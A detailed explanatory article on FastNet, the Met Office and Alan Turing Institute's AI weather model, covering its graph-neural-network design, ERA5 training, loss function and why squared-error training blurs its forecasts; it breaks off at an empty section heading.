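# FastNet: the AI weather model of the Met Office and the Alan Turing Institute

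## What is FastNet, and how does it differ from a conventional weather model?

FastNet is an experimental weather model that forecasts the whole globe up to ten days ahead. The Met Office, the UK's national weather service, and the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and artificial intelligence, have been developing it together since 2023. Conventional models forecast the weather by solving the equations that govern the atmosphere. FastNet instead learned from four decades of past weather how the atmosphere tends to change over six hours, and it applies those patterns to today's weather to make a forecast.

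The Met Office was still testing FastNet in November 2026. The project's web page, *Artificial Intelligence for Numerical Weather Prediction*, describes this stage as "pre-operational evaluation". Weather services run operational models routinely to produce their official forecasts. FastNet also runs daily, but only as a research trial, and the Met Office does not use its output in the public forecast.

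FastNet is named after Fastnet, one of the 31 sea areas in the Shipping Forecast, the radio bulletin for sailors around the British Isles. According to the Met Office's July 2026 news release *New research shows AI can produce trustworthy, physically realistic weather forecasts*, the name also refers to Vice-Admiral Robert FitzRoy, who founded the Met Office and laid the groundwork for the bulletin.

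### How a conventional forecast comes about

FastNet replaces only one part of the forecasting process. To show which part, this section follows an ordinary forecast from the beginning. The example is the Met Office's global forecast that starts from midnight Universal Time.

It begins with observations from satellites, weather balloons, aircraft, ships, buoys and land stations. *Data assimilation for numerical weather prediction* (Thomas, 2025), a set of slides by a Met Office scientist, puts the number collected at about 385 million a day. Satellites supply 90 to 95 per cent of the observations that the global system uses. Their instruments mostly record radiation, from which the system has to infer temperature and humidity. Balloons and ground stations supply far fewer readings but measure the weather directly, and Thomas credits such conventional observations with about a fifth of the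 total effect on forecasts. A reading has to arrive within 2 hours and 20 minutes of midnight to be used.

The system then discards most of the readings, keeping only about 5 per cent by Thomas's figures. It rejects some because they are faulty or physically implausible, and many more because they are too close together. Neighbouring satellite readings tend to share the same errors, so a hundred of them carry much less than a hundred times the information of one, and processing them all would take more time than a forecaster has.

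Observations alone cannot give a full picture of the atmosphere. ECMWF's *Fact sheet* explains that they are unevenly spread and contain errors. (ECMWF is the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, an intergovernmental body that runs its own global models.) Weather services fill the gaps with a short forecast from the previous round, called the background. They combine it with the new observations in a process called data assimilation. The result, called the analysis, is the best estimate of the state of the atmosphere at one moment and the starting point for the next forecast.

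Forecasters give more weight to the ingredients they trust more. Suppose the background gives 10 °C for a village in Devon and a thermometer there reads 12 °C. If both have the same typical error, the best compromise is 11 °C. Weights are proportional to the inverse square of the error, so if the thermometer's typical error is half as large, its reading gets four times the weight and the compromise moves to 11.6 °C. The real system does this for millions of values at once and uses the links between them. In an example from a Met Office blog post on data assimilation, a drop in air pressure at one place leads the system to adjust the wind there too, even if nobody measured the wind. The Met Office repeats the procedure every six hours for the globe and every hour for the UK.

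The Met Office then runs the forecast on its Global Model, a physics-based model of the whole world. The model divides the atmosphere into a grid with points about 10 km apart at the latitude of the UK, stacked in 70 levels, for a total of roughly 350 million points. A supercomputer applies the equations of fluid motion across the grid to calculate what the air will be doing four minutes later. It then uses that result to calculate the next four minutes, and so on. A six-day forecast takes 2,160 such steps. The model uses approximate formulas, called parameterisations, to represent anything too small for the grid to show, such as a single small cloud.

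According to Thomas, in June 2025 the system took 58 minutes to run a seven-day forecast on 414 nodes, the linked computers that make up a supercomputer. All the data assimilation used about as much computing as one day of forecast. So stepping the equations forward took roughly seven-eighths of the computing, and an AI weather model replaces this part.

The Met Office runs a second physics-based model, the UKV, to forecast the UK's weather in more detail. Its grid points are 1.5 km apart over the UK and Ireland, and it calculates the weather in one-minute steps. Because it covers only a limited area, it relies on the Global Model for weather entering from outside. Both models run on software called the Unified Model, which a newer framework, Momentum, is gradually replacing. Some recent Met Office pages already use the new name.

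### What FastNet replaces and what it still needs

FastNet starts from an analysis and predicts the state of the atmosphere six hours later in a single pass. The Global Model needs 90 steps for the same period. FastNet then uses its output as its next input, and 40 passes make a ten-day forecast. It runs on a single A100, a graphics processor common in AI work, according to the *Model Card for FastNet-global*, which the Met Office and the Alan Turing Institute published with the public release of version 1.1.

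FastNet runs on one processor and the conventional model on 414 nodes, but they do different jobs. The table compares FastNet 1.1 with the two physics-based models. The details of those two models come from the Met Office's *Numerical weather prediction models* and describe the system in use since January 2026.

| | Global Model | UKV | FastNet 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area | Globe | UK and Ireland | Globe |
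| Grid spacing | About 10 km | 1.5 km (4 km towards the edges) | About 104 km |
| Vertical detail | 70 levels | 70 levels | 13 levels plus the surface |
| One step covers | 4 minutes | 1 minute | 6 hours |
| How far ahead | 6 days or 2½ days, depending on the run | 5 days, 54 hours or 12 hours, depending on the run | Up to 10 days |

At each level, the Global Model has about 120 times as many points as FastNet 1.1, and it calculates the ocean as well as the atmosphere. FastNet therefore needs less computing partly because it calculates less. It also needs less because it learned in training how the weather changes, so it does not have to calculate those changes in four-minute steps. Training takes computing too, but the developers do it once for each version rather than once for each forecast.

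FastNet still depends on physics-based models. It needs an analysis to start a forecast, and an analysis includes a physics-based forecast called the background. In the daily trial, FastNet starts from the Global Model's analysis.

FastNet's training data have a similar origin. The model learned from ERA5, a reanalysis in which ECMWF reconstructed past global weather hour by hour over many decades. *Technical overview and architecture of the FastNet Machine Learning weather prediction model* (Daub, Dunstan and colleagues, 2025) explains that a weather service's archived analyses vary in character over the years because the service keeps upgrading its model, whereas ECMWF produced ERA5 with one fixed version. ECMWF could also use observations made after the moment being reconstructed, which forecasters don't have at the time. FastNet's developers trained version 1.0 on the years 1980 to 2021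 and kept 2022 for testing.

ERA5 therefore combines observations with the output of a physics-based model, which filled the gaps where observations were sparse. An AI weather model trained on ERA5 learns these estimates along with the observations. According to the abstract of *WeatherNext 3*, which describes a Google DeepMind model, this is a general weakness of leading AI weather models, because any biases in the analysis pass into the forecast.

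Other developers are trying to make AI models less dependent on physics-based ones. WeatherNext 3 takes in recent satellite data directly and trains partly on weather station readings. ECMWF has gone further with an experimental system, AI-DOP, which learns from observations alone and needs neither an analysis to start from nor a reanalysis to train on. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) reports that two versions now run every day on observations as they arrive. FastNet takes the more usual approach of starting from an analysis and training on a reanalysis, and the Met Office does not expect it to make physics-based models redundant. The Met Office's *AI in weather science* describes the supercomputer as remaining "as important as ever", both for running physics-based forecasts and for producing some of the data that AI weather models train on.

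### Terms for describing and judging a forecast

Lead time is the time between a forecast's start and the moment it describes. A forecast that starts at noon on Monday and describes noon on Thursday has a lead time of 72 hours. Forecasts generally get worse as lead time grows, so comparing the accuracy of two models means little without specifying the lead time.

A model's grid spacing is the distance between neighbouring points where it tracks the weather. FastNet has used two global grids. The coarser one, O96, has points about 104 km apart, roughly the distance from London to Southampton, and the finer one, N320, has points about 31 km apart. The UKV's grid spacing is 1.5 km. A model needs several points across a feature to show its shape, so FastNet cannot represent a thunderstorm 10 km wide on either global grid, but the UKV can.

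The usual accuracy score is the root mean squared error (RMSE), which is the square root of the average squared difference between forecast and outcome across all places and times. Lower scores are better, and squaring makes large errors count heavily. If one model is 2 °C out on each of four days, and another is exactly right on three days but 4 °C out on the fourth, both have an RMSE of 2 °C, even though the second model's average error is half as large. RMSE therefore favours forecasts that avoid large errors, and a cautious forecast can score well without looking much like real weather.

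A deterministic forecast gives a single outcome, such as rain in Leeds on Saturday afternoon. An ensemble is a set of forecasts run from slightly different starting states, often with small changes to the model as well, to show the range of possible outcomes. Each run of the Met Office's global ensemble has 18 forecasts, or members. If 13 of them bring rain to Leeds, the chance of rain is about 70 per cent. The ensemble forecasts ten days ahead on a 20 km grid, which is coarser than the Global Model's. The published versions of FastNet are all deterministic, but the Met Office wants to base its forecasting on ensembles. *On the path to delivering next generation UK weather forecasts*, from the Met Office, presents ensembles that need little computing power as a potential major benefit of AI, because a service could then run a great many forecasts.

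### The versions of FastNet

Daub and colleagues described version 1.0 in a technical report in September 2025. They trained models with the same basic design on both global grids. The coarser O96 model gave their best results, with much less computing than the finer one.

Version 1.1 appeared in a preprint the same month, with a revised loss function. This is the number that training minimises, so it defines what counts as a bad forecast. *FastNet* (Dunstan, Strickson and colleagues, 2025) combined several changes to the loss function to make the forecasts more physically realistic. The journal *Artificial Intelligence for the Earth Systems* published the paper in 2026. Version 1.1, on the O96 grid, is the first version that outsiders can download and run. The model card offers it for research and rules out operational forecasting and public warnings.

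The developers are building version 2 on Anemoi, open-source software for AI weather models that ECMWF and several European weather services maintain together. They plan no further updates to the version 1 code.

The most recent published work is *Scale-aware and spatially-localised optimisation of kilometre-scale MLWP models* (Chappell, Arana and colleagues, October 2026). It presents an experimental configuration that forecasts the UK on a 1.5 km grid and the globe on the 31 km grid at the same time. The configuration also uses Anemoi, and the paper describes it as part of the work towards a regional FastNet. The published comparisons between FastNet and the Global Model cover versions 1.0 and 1.1. The UK configuration has a much finer grid, regional training data and different software, so those scores are weak evidence of how well it forecasts local weather such as showers.

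## How does FastNet compute a forecast?

For each six-hour step, the global model in version 1 of FastNet uses a neural network to predict how much every weather value will change, based on the weather over the whole globe at the start of the step. (A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic whose constants come from training, not from a programmer.) FastNet adds those changes to the starting values to get the forecast for six hours later.

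The network has three parts. An encoder maps the weather data from the grid to the mesh, a coarser set of linked points. A processor does most of the computing on the mesh, and a decoder maps the result back to the grid. On the coarser O96 grid, one step goes as follows.

### What goes in

The O96 grid, which ECMWF's AI weather model AIFS also uses, has 40,320 points (Lang, Alexe and colleagues, 2024, *AIFS*). For each point, FastNet takes in 85 numbers, which Daub and colleagues list.

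| Group | Variables | Numbers per grid point | Does FastNet predict them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper air, at 13 pressure levels | Temperature, specific humidity, geopotential, west–east wind, south–north wind | 65 | Yes |
| Surface | Surface pressure, mean sea-level pressure, temperature of the land or sea surface, air temperature and dewpoint at 2 m, two components of the wind at 10 m | 7 | Yes |
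| Fixed or computed in advance | Land or sea, height of the land, variation and slope of terrain too fine for the grid, sunlight at the top of the atmosphere, and a sine and cosine each for the sun's hour angle, the time of year, latitude and longitude | 13 | No |

FastNet uses pressure levels instead of heights. The 1000 hPa level is close to the sea surface, the 500 hPa level is about 5.5 km up and the 50 hPa level is about 20 km up. Geopotential indicates how high a pressure level is at each place, so a map of it shows the large areas of high and low pressure. The model receives angles and dates as pairs of sines and cosines because longitudes of 359° and 1° are close together on the globe but far apart as plain numbers.

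The input for the whole globe is therefore about 3.4 million numbers, and the output, with 72 predicted variables per point, is about 2.9 million. AIFS predicts rainfall as an output-only variable, but version 1 of FastNet has no such variables and forecasts neither rain nor cloud.

Raw geopotential values can reach tens of thousands or more, while specific humidity is at most a few hundredths. To put the weather variables on a similar scale, FastNet subtracts each variable's average at each level and divides the result by its standard deviation (its typical distance from the average). For example, if the temperature at some level averages −20 °C with a standard deviation of 10 degrees, a value of −5 °C becomes 1.5.

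### The mesh

The mesh starts as an icosahedron, a solid with 12 corners, 30 edges and 20 triangular faces. FastNet's developers place the corners on the globe, add a point in the middle of each edge and push it out to the globe's surface. This divides each triangle into four smaller ones. The developers then repeat the procedure.

Each subdivision adds one point per edge and quadruples the number of edges. The number of points therefore grows from 12 to 12 + 30 = 42, then to 42 + 120 = 162, and after *n* subdivisions it is 10 × 4ⁿ + 2. The O96 model uses five subdivisions, which give 10,242 mesh points. The model for the finer N320 grid uses six, which give 40,962.

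Neighbouring points on the O96 model's mesh are about 2 to 2.5 degrees (220 to 280 km) apart. The mesh is deliberately coarser than the weather grid so that the heaviest computing runs on a quarter as many points. Its triangles also cover the globe almost evenly, whereas a regular latitude-longitude grid would waste computation near the poles, where its points crowd together.

Each mesh point holds 768 numbers, compared with 85 at each grid point. The developers don't assign the 768 numbers fixed physical meanings, such as humidity for the 200th. They train the encoder, processor and decoder together, and training adjusts all three so that the numbers help to predict the weather.

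### Message passing

FastNet is a graph neural network. A graph here is a set of points with links between some of them. The network updates the numbers at each point using the numbers at the points linked to it. Each update is called a round of message passing.

Daub and colleagues describe a round with two equations. Write xᵤ for the list of numbers at point u, and eᵥᵤ for the list that belongs to the link from point v to point u, which describes such things as the link's length and direction. For every link, the network computes a message from the numbers at both ends and on the link itself:

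mᵥᵤ = ψ(xᵥ, xᵤ, eᵥᵤ)

It then adds up all the messages arriving at u and combines the total with the numbers already there:

hᵤ = φ(xᵤ, Σᵥ mᵥᵤ)

Both ψ and φ are small neural networks. FastNet adds hᵤ to the old xᵤ, and the sum becomes the new xᵤ for the next round. The message, in turn, replaces the old numbers on the link. (*FastNet*, the paper on version 1.1, describes the messages slightly differently, as depending on the sending point and the link but not on the receiving point.)

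A graph of three points in a row, A, B and C, illustrates the procedure. Links join A to B and B to C. Each point holds one number instead of 768, with 16 at A and 0 at B and C. Simple formulas replace the learned functions. ψ is a quarter of the difference between sender and receiver, (xᵥ − xᵤ)/4, and φ returns the sum of the messages. The example ignores the links' own numbers.

In the first round, the message from A to B is (16 − 0)/4 = 4, and the message from B to A is (0 − 16)/4 = −4. B and C hold the same value, so the messages between them are 0. A falls to 12 and B rises to 4. In the second round, the message from A to B is (12 − 4)/4 = 2, and the message from B to C is (4 − 0)/4 = 1. The messages in the opposite directions are −2 and −1. B gains 2 from A and loses 1 to C.

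| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| After round 1 | 12 | 4 | 0 |
| After round 2 | 10 | 5 | 1 |

With these functions, the toy graph behaves like heat spreading along a rod. FastNet's functions are learned and can respond to hundreds of numbers at once in much more complicated ways. In both, information travels one link per round, so the value at A in the toy graph has no effect on C until the second round.

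### Encoder and processor

The encoder is a single round of message passing on one-way links from the grid to the mesh. Each grid point links to its two nearest mesh points, giving 80,640 links, so each mesh point receives weather data from about eight grid points on average.

Daub and colleagues also tried linking each mesh point to every grid point within a fixed distance. On the O96 grid the two methods gave similar accuracy. On N320 the fixed-distance method was slightly more accurate, with errors about 2 per cent lower at long lead times and 5 to 10 per cent lower at short ones for most variables. The researchers caution that global averages could hide local forecast flaws caused by the way the grid and mesh connect, which they did not examine in detail.

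The processor then runs 16 rounds of message passing on the mesh. Each round has its own learned versions of ψ and φ. Within a round, the same ψ applies to every link and the same φ to every point, whether over the Sahara or the Pacific. The network can still treat the two regions differently because its inputs include latitude, longitude, terrain and whether the surface is land or sea.

### Why the mesh keeps its long links

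When the developers subdivide the mesh, they keep the links from every earlier stage, so the finished mesh has links of six different lengths. The shortest connect neighbours, and the longest are the edges of the original icosahedron, each about 7,000 km long.

Five subdivisions split each original edge into 32 short links. With short links alone, a signal would need 32 rounds to travel along an original edge and 96 to reach the opposite side of the globe, but the processor has only 16. With the long links, a signal can travel between any two mesh points in at most 13 rounds. Each subdivision placed its new points midway between two older ones, so every point is at most five links from one of the original 12 points. Those 12 are at most three links apart, and reaching the destination from there takes at most five more links.

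The mesh needs few extra links to reach this far. A mesh with five subdivisions has 61,440 short links and 81,900 links in all, counting each direction separately, according to *GraphCast* (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022), which introduced the Google DeepMind model that FastNet's mesh comes from. Linking every point directly to every other would take about 105 million links.

Air in a strong jet stream travels perhaps 1,200 km in six hours, so it is not obvious that a six-hour forecast needs connections across the whole planet. Lam and colleagues tested this by training a second GraphCast with only the short links. It did worse on every variable, except at the 50 hPa level beyond five days. Accuracy fell most for geopotential and, in the first five days, for sea-level pressure. Without the long links, GraphCast could not beat ECMWF's leading physics-based model on geopotential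 in those five days.

FastNet may gain less from long links than GraphCast does. The mesh points in FastNet's O96 model are about twice as far apart as GraphCast's, so 16 rounds on short links carry a signal roughly 4,000 km in FastNet and 2,000 km in GraphCast. Daub and colleagues do not report the same test for FastNet.

### Back to the grid

The decoder links each grid point to its three nearest mesh points. It passes the numbers from each mesh point through a small neural network and joins the results into one list, which another network turns into 72 values. Joining the results, rather than adding them up as the processor does, keeps the three contributions separate.

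The 72 values are the predicted changes in the weather over the next six hours. For example, if the sea-level pressure at a grid point in the Irish Sea is 1,012 hPa and the decoder's output, converted back to ordinary units, is −3 hPa, the forecast for six hours later is 1,009 hPa.

FastNet's network only has to learn how the weather changes over six hours. If it produced only zeros, FastNet would forecast that the weather stays as it is, which is already a fair guess because most of the atmosphere looks much the same after six hours. *Advancing Parsimonious Deep Learning Weather Prediction using the HEALPix Mesh* (2023) compares this approach to conventional methods for solving differential equations, which work out how fast each quantity is changing and move it forward one time step.

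Tests on other models give the choice qualified support. *SciVid* (2025), which applied video models to scientific tasks, compared predicting the change with predicting the full state on weather data. Predicting the change gave more accurate forecasts but left spurious fine-grained patterns, most visibly in humidity. Predicting the full state removed those patterns but made the forecasts too smooth. Full-state prediction also improved much more with longer training, so part of the accuracy gap may reflect how quickly models learn with each approach.

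### One starting state

FastNet starts from the state of the atmosphere at a single moment. Many similar models use two states, the present one and the one from six hours earlier. Lam and colleagues explain that no dataset captures the atmosphere completely, so the recent past may help fill in what the present state leaves out. In their early experiments, two states worked better than one, but a third added too little to justify the extra memory. AIFS also uses two states, and ECMWF kept that design in the version described in *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025).

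Daub and colleagues found that extra history did not improve FastNet's performance and increased the computation needed to run it, so they left it out. They give no figures for the comparison. One state may be enough because it already includes the wind. Pressure, temperature and wind at 13 levels contain much of the information about which way a storm is heading, which a single map of pressure would not show.

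The finding may not hold for every model or every lead time. *Demystifying Data-Driven Probabilistic Medium-Range Weather Forecasting* (2026), which describes another AI weather model, found that giving the model one additional past state made forecasts more stable at longer lead times. FastNet's choice does have a practical advantage, because a forecast needs only one analysis to start.

### From six hours to ten days

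The 40 steps of a ten-day forecast, each starting from the output of the last, form what modellers call a rollout. If F stands for encoder, processor and decoder together, each step is

weather in six hours = weather now + F(weather now)

The 13 fixed or precomputed inputs do not come from the model's output. Latitude and terrain stay the same, and FastNet supplies new values for the sun's position and the time of year at each step.

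FastNet receives no new observations after the forecast starts, so errors carry over from one step to the next. If the first step places a storm 50 km too far east, the second starts from the misplaced storm. To prepare the model for this, the developers also train it on several steps in a row.

*Forecasting Global Weather with Graph Neural Networks* (Keisler, 2022) uses six-hour steps as a compromise, because shorter steps are easier to learn but require more repetitions. Pangu-Weather, an AI model from Huawei, has separate networks for steps of 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours. With the 24-hour network, it can reach ten days in ten steps, which gives errors fewer chances to build up. FastNet has only the six-hour step. A forecast that starts at midnight therefore gives the weather at 6 am, noon and 6 pm, but not the mid-afternoon peak in temperature or anything else in between.

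### Where the design comes from

Little of this architecture is new, and FastNet's developers credit its sources. Keisler, who drew on earlier work on simulating physical systems, was the first to forecast global weather with an encoder, processor and decoder made of graph neural networks. Like FastNet, his model used an icosahedral mesh, took in a single state and predicted the six-hour change. It ran nine rounds of message passing, only between neighbouring mesh points. GraphCast added links between distant mesh points and increased the number of rounds to 16, and FastNet adopted both changes.

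Like AIFS, FastNet uses reduced Gaussian grids, which have fewer points on the circles of latitude near the poles. One such grid, N320, has 542,080 points, whereas a latitude–longitude grid of similar detail has 1,038,240. The first version of AIFS also used a mesh of about 10,000 points, close to the size of FastNet's, and linked each grid point to the three nearest mesh points when converting from the mesh back to the grid. ECMWF has since replaced the message passing in AIFS's processor with a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. AIFS's transformer lets each point use information directly from many others in nearby bands of latitude.

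| | Keisler | GraphCast | AIFS (since February 2024) | FastNet (O96) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points on the weather grid | 65,160 | 1,038,240 | 542,080 | 40,320 |
| Points in the processor | 5,882 | 40,962 | 40,320 | 10,242 |
| Rounds or layers in the processor | 9 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Starting states | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

FastNet's developers borrowed the architecture deliberately. *FastNet* points out that quite different designs all produce competitive forecasts. It argues that once a design meets certain minimum requirements, the training data, the setup of the learning task and the model's efficiency matter as well, possibly more. The paper's own contribution is to the learning task, through the loss function.

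### Hardware

The public version of FastNet can run on an ordinary computer processor as well as on a single A100, according to the model card from the Met Office and the Alan Turing Institute. For the graphics-processor version, the model card recommends an Nvidia chip of the A100's generation or later. The download contains the trained model, which can make forecasts but does not support further training.

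A ten-day FastNet forecast probably takes a few minutes at most on an A100. This is an estimate based on related models, because the card gives no running time. The Met Office describes machine-learning forecasts in general as "significantly faster and at lower computational cost" than traditional methods, but gives no figures. Keisler's model takes 0.04 seconds per step on an A100 once it has loaded, or 1.6 seconds for ten days. AIFS takes about two and a half minutes for ten days on the same chip, including the time to read and write data. GraphCast takes less than one minute on a Google TPU v4, a chip built for AI. FastNet's O96 grid is smaller than any of theirs, though its processor does more work than Keisler's.

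## How is FastNet trained, and why does training blur its forecasts?

FastNet's developers train it on past weather. They give the network the weather at one moment, compare its six-hour forecast with the ERA5 data for six hours later, and adjust the network to reduce the error, which they measure mainly as squared error. FastNet's forecasts blur mainly because squared error favours a vague forecast over a definite one when the position of a storm or front is uncertain.

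### The training data

FastNet uses only a small part of ERA5. *ERA5 atmospheric reanalysis* (Hersbach, 2023) describes the full dataset, which covers every hour since January 1940 on 137 levels and which ECMWF updates daily with a five-day delay. FastNet's developers use 13 pressure levels and four snapshots a day, at midnight, 6 am, noon and 6 pm Universal Time. The years 1980 to 2021 provide about 61,000 snapshots. The developers use nearly every snapshot both as the starting point for one forecast and as the correct answer for another. For the O96 model, they first convert the data from ERA5's N320 grid.

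A reanalysis suits this purpose because it avoids the breaks that system upgrades leave in an archive of everyday analyses. In a talk on ERA5, Hersbach (2023) showed how large those changes can be by comparing ECMWF's systems of February 1985 and May 2011. Between those dates the grid became much finer, and both the model and the data assimilation improved. Subich, Husain and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*, attribute ERA5's popularity among AI developers to its quality and its consistency since 1979.

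One drawback of ERA5's use of later observations is that FastNet trains on starting states a little better than any forecaster has in real time. ECMWF processes the observations in 12-hour windows, from 9 am to 9 pm and from 9 pm to 9 am, so the estimate for midnight can draw on readings taken as late as 9 the next morning. Daub and colleagues say that FastNet needs more testing on everyday analyses before the Met Office can rely on it.

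### What counts as an error

As the loss function for version 1.0, Daub and colleagues used a weighted mean squared error (MSE):

L = average of Σⱼ sⱼ wⱼ (x̂ⱼ − xⱼ)²

Here x̂ⱼ is FastNet's forecast of variable j at one grid point, and xⱼ is the ERA5 value. The sum runs over the 72 predicted variables, counting temperature at 500 hPa and at 850 hPa as two. The average is over all grid points, all starting states the network is processing, and all six-hour steps in the forecast. Every grid point has equal weight because the points in FastNet's grids are spaced almost evenly over the globe.

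The weight wⱼ reflects how much each variable matters to the developers. For upper-air variables, it is proportional to pressure. The pressures of the 13 levels add up to 6,025 hPa, so the weight is 1,000/6,025, or about 0.17, near the surface and 50/6,025, or about 0.008, at a height of 20 km. An error near the surface therefore counts 20 times as much as the same error at 20 km. Among the surface variables, air temperature at 2 m has a weight of 1 and the other six have 0.1 each. Temperature at 2 m therefore counts as much as temperature at all 13 upper-air levels together, and ten times as much as sea-level pressure.

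The weight sⱼ corrects for some variables changing faster than others. It is 1 divided by the variance (the square of the standard deviation) of the variable's six-hour changes. Suppose the temperature high in the stratosphere typically changes by 1 degree in six hours and the temperature of the ground by 5 degrees. The values of sⱼ are then 1 and 1/25. An error of 0.5 degrees in the stratosphere scores 1 × 0.5² = 0.25, and an error of 2.5 degrees at the ground scores 2.5²/25 = 0.25. Each error is half of the typical change, so they count equally before wⱼ is applied. Without sⱼ, the ground error would count 25 times as much as the stratospheric one, and training would concentrate on the variables that change most.

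With this scaling, a forecast that the weather will not change scores about 1 for every variable, before wⱼ is applied. If FastNet scores 0.1 for a variable, its squared error is about a tenth of that forecast's.

The developers chose these weights but are not sure they are the best. *FastNet* suggests that a higher weight on geopotential might correct the model's relatively poor short-range forecasts of 500 hPa geopotential, but leaves testing this to future work.

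### Pre-training on single steps

In the first stage of training, called pre-training, FastNet makes only single six-hour forecasts. The training software takes a batch of 16 starting states, computes the loss and calculates how a small change in each of the network's constants would affect it. It then shifts every constant slightly in the direction that lowers the loss and moves to the next batch. A pass through all the training data, called an epoch, takes about 3,800 updates. Daub and colleagues ran 100 epochs, which works out at roughly two updates a second for the O96 model.

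A setting called the learning rate controls how large the updates are. For the O96 model it peaks at 0.001 and then falls gradually, so the network makes finer adjustments later in training.

The developers trained the O96 model on eight A100 graphics processors (GPUs). Each GPU held a copy of the whole network and handled two of the 16 starting states. The GPUs then combined their results so that every copy received the same update. The N320 model has 13 times as many grid points, and they trained it on 24 GPUs with one starting state on each.

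### Fine-tuning on rollouts

During pre-training, FastNet always starts from ERA5, never from its own less accurate output. The second stage, fine-tuning, fills this gap with rollouts.

With a rollout of two steps, FastNet forecasts 6 am from the midnight state and then noon from its own 6 am forecast. The software compares both forecasts with ERA5 and averages the errors. Its updates to the network account for how the first step affected the second, so the network learns to produce forecasts that are also good starting points for the next step. The developers lengthened the O96 model's rollouts one step at a time, from two to twelve, and trained for one epoch at each length. They set the learning rate to 0.0000001, a ten-thousandth of its earlier peak, which limits the damage to what the network has already learned.

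Rollouts take a lot of memory because the software has to keep intermediate results from every step until it has worked out the updates. For the N320 model, the developers split the network itself across the 24 GPUs. This reduces the memory needed on each GPU but makes the GPUs exchange much more data. The developers stopped at rollouts of seven steps.

| | O96 (104 km) | N320 (31 km) |
|---|---|---|
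| GPUs for pre-training | 8 | 24 |
| Time for pre-training | 2.25 days | 5.75 days |
| Pre-training in GPU-hours | 432 | 3,312 |
| Longest rollout in fine-tuning | 12 steps (72 hours) | 7 steps (42 hours) |
| Time for fine-tuning | 76 hours | 47 hours |

A GPU-hour is one GPU working for one hour. Pre-training took nearly eight times as many GPU-hours on the finer grid. The O96 model's fine-tuning took longer only because it continued to twelve steps. Daub and colleagues eventually chose the seven-step version, which probably took about 27 of the 76 hours, if the time for each epoch is proportional to the number of steps.

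Both models took little computing time to train compared with others in the field. Subich and colleagues put the training time of several AI models with grids like N320 at about one GPU-year, or 8,760 GPU-hours, on similar hardware. FastNet's N320 model took about half that, and pre-training the O96 model took about a twentieth.

All these figures come from Daub and colleagues and describe version 1.0. The other 2025 paper, *FastNet*, gives a somewhat different schedule. The model was trained on data from 1980 to 2020, and 2021 was kept for validation, so that settings could be compared during development without using the test year, 2022. Pre-training lasted 150 epochs instead of 100, and rollouts ran for up to twelve steps. The model card from the Met Office and the Alan Turing Institute helps to explain the twelve-step rollouts, at least for version 1.1. It lists fine-tuning with weighted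 MSE on seven-step rollouts, then a further stage of up to twelve steps in which a loss function that discourages blurring replaces the MSE.

### Why a blurred forecast scores better

Meteorologists have long known that squared error penalises a misplaced feature twice, which they call the double penalty. For example, suppose a gust 10 m/s stronger than the surrounding wind hits the left of two neighbouring grid cells and misses the right. The table gives the total squared error across both cells for four possible forecasts.

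| Forecast | Error, left cell | Error, right cell | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gust of 10 in the left cell | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gust of 10 in the right cell | −10 | +10 | 100 + 100 = 200 |
| No gust | −10 | 0 | 100 |
| Gust of 5 in both cells | −5 | +5 | 25 + 25 = 50 |

The forecast that puts the gust one cell out has the largest error, although it would be the most useful to somebody deciding whether to secure a crane. It is penalised once for missing the gust in the left cell and again for predicting one in the right cell. Forecasting no gust halves the error, and spreading a weak gust over both cells halves it again.

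A perfect forecast would still be better than a smeared one, but the starting state does not always contain enough information to tell where the gust will be. If both cells are equally likely, a forecast that puts the gust in one of them scores 0 half of the time and 200 the other half. That averages 100, while the smeared forecast scores 50 every time.

With four equally likely cells, forecasting the gust in one of them scores 150 on average, forecasting no gust scores 100, and forecasting 2.5 in every cell scores 75. The more places the gust could be, the flatter the best-scoring forecast becomes. In general, the forecast with the lowest expected squared error is the average of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. That average may not resemble any of them, and in this example none of the possible outcomes has a wind of 2.5 m/s in all four cells.

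Subich and colleagues, who work at Canada's environment department, put this into a formula. Suppose that some feature of the weather varies around its average by a typical amount of 1. A model's forecasts of it vary by a typical amount σ, and their correlation with the real weather is ρ. (A correlation of 1 means that forecast and weather rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they are unrelated.) The expected squared error is

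σ² + 1 − 2σρ

and it is smallest when σ equals ρ. If the correlation is 0.6, forecasts with realistic ups and downs (σ = 1) have an expected error of 0.8. Shrinking the ups and downs to 60 per cent of their real size lowers it to 0.64, even though the model has learned nothing more about the weather. If the correlation is 0, the best a model can do is to forecast the average every time.

The researchers then show that squared error for a whole weather map splits into contributions from each spatial scale, so the same rule applies to each scale separately. A model can predict a high-pressure system thousands of kilometres across with a correlation close to 1 for several days, so the forecast keeps almost all of the system's strength. Small features become unpredictable much sooner, and training with MSE weakens them accordingly. The forecasts therefore lose fine detail first, and lose more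 of it as lead time grows.

To test whether real training follows the formula, Subich and colleagues trained a version of GraphCast on a 1° grid, similar in detail to O96. They tracked temperature patterns with a wavelength of about 400 km at 850 hPa, roughly 1.5 km up. After a short initial adjustment, the strength of the forecast patterns stayed close to their correlation with the truth. GraphCast first smoothed the patterns, then partly restored them as it learned to predict them. Extending training to twelve-step rollouts increased the smoothing at longer lead times.

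FastNet behaves in much the same way. According to *FastNet*, an O96 model trained with MSE produces less variation than ERA5 at wavelengths below about 4,000 km, and the shortfall grows with lead time. Chappell and colleagues found that MSE training also left their UK forecasts short of fine detail, especially in wind and rainfall, even on a much finer 1.5 km grid. Subich and colleagues mention models with very different designs, including one with no underlying grid, that still produce smooth forecasts. These findings suggest that the loss function contributes more to blurring than the architecture does.

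The double penalty also worsens the scores of physics-based models, but it doesn't shape their forecasts. They compute one physically plausible course of events from the equations, so they produce sharp storms even when the storms are in the wrong place. An AI model can therefore get a better RMSE partly by being smoother, which makes comparisons between the two awkward.

Blurring may matter little to someone who needs a region's average temperature for next Thursday, but it can matter a great deal to someone who has to issue a wind warning. In its July 2026 news release, the Met Office warns that AI models commonly blur features such as cold fronts and tightly wound storm centres, which can hide important signals. Subich and colleagues give the example of storm Eunice, which struck north-western Europe in February 2022. GraphCast's forecast from three and a half days before made the storm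 too weak and too smooth.

### How long should the training rollouts be?

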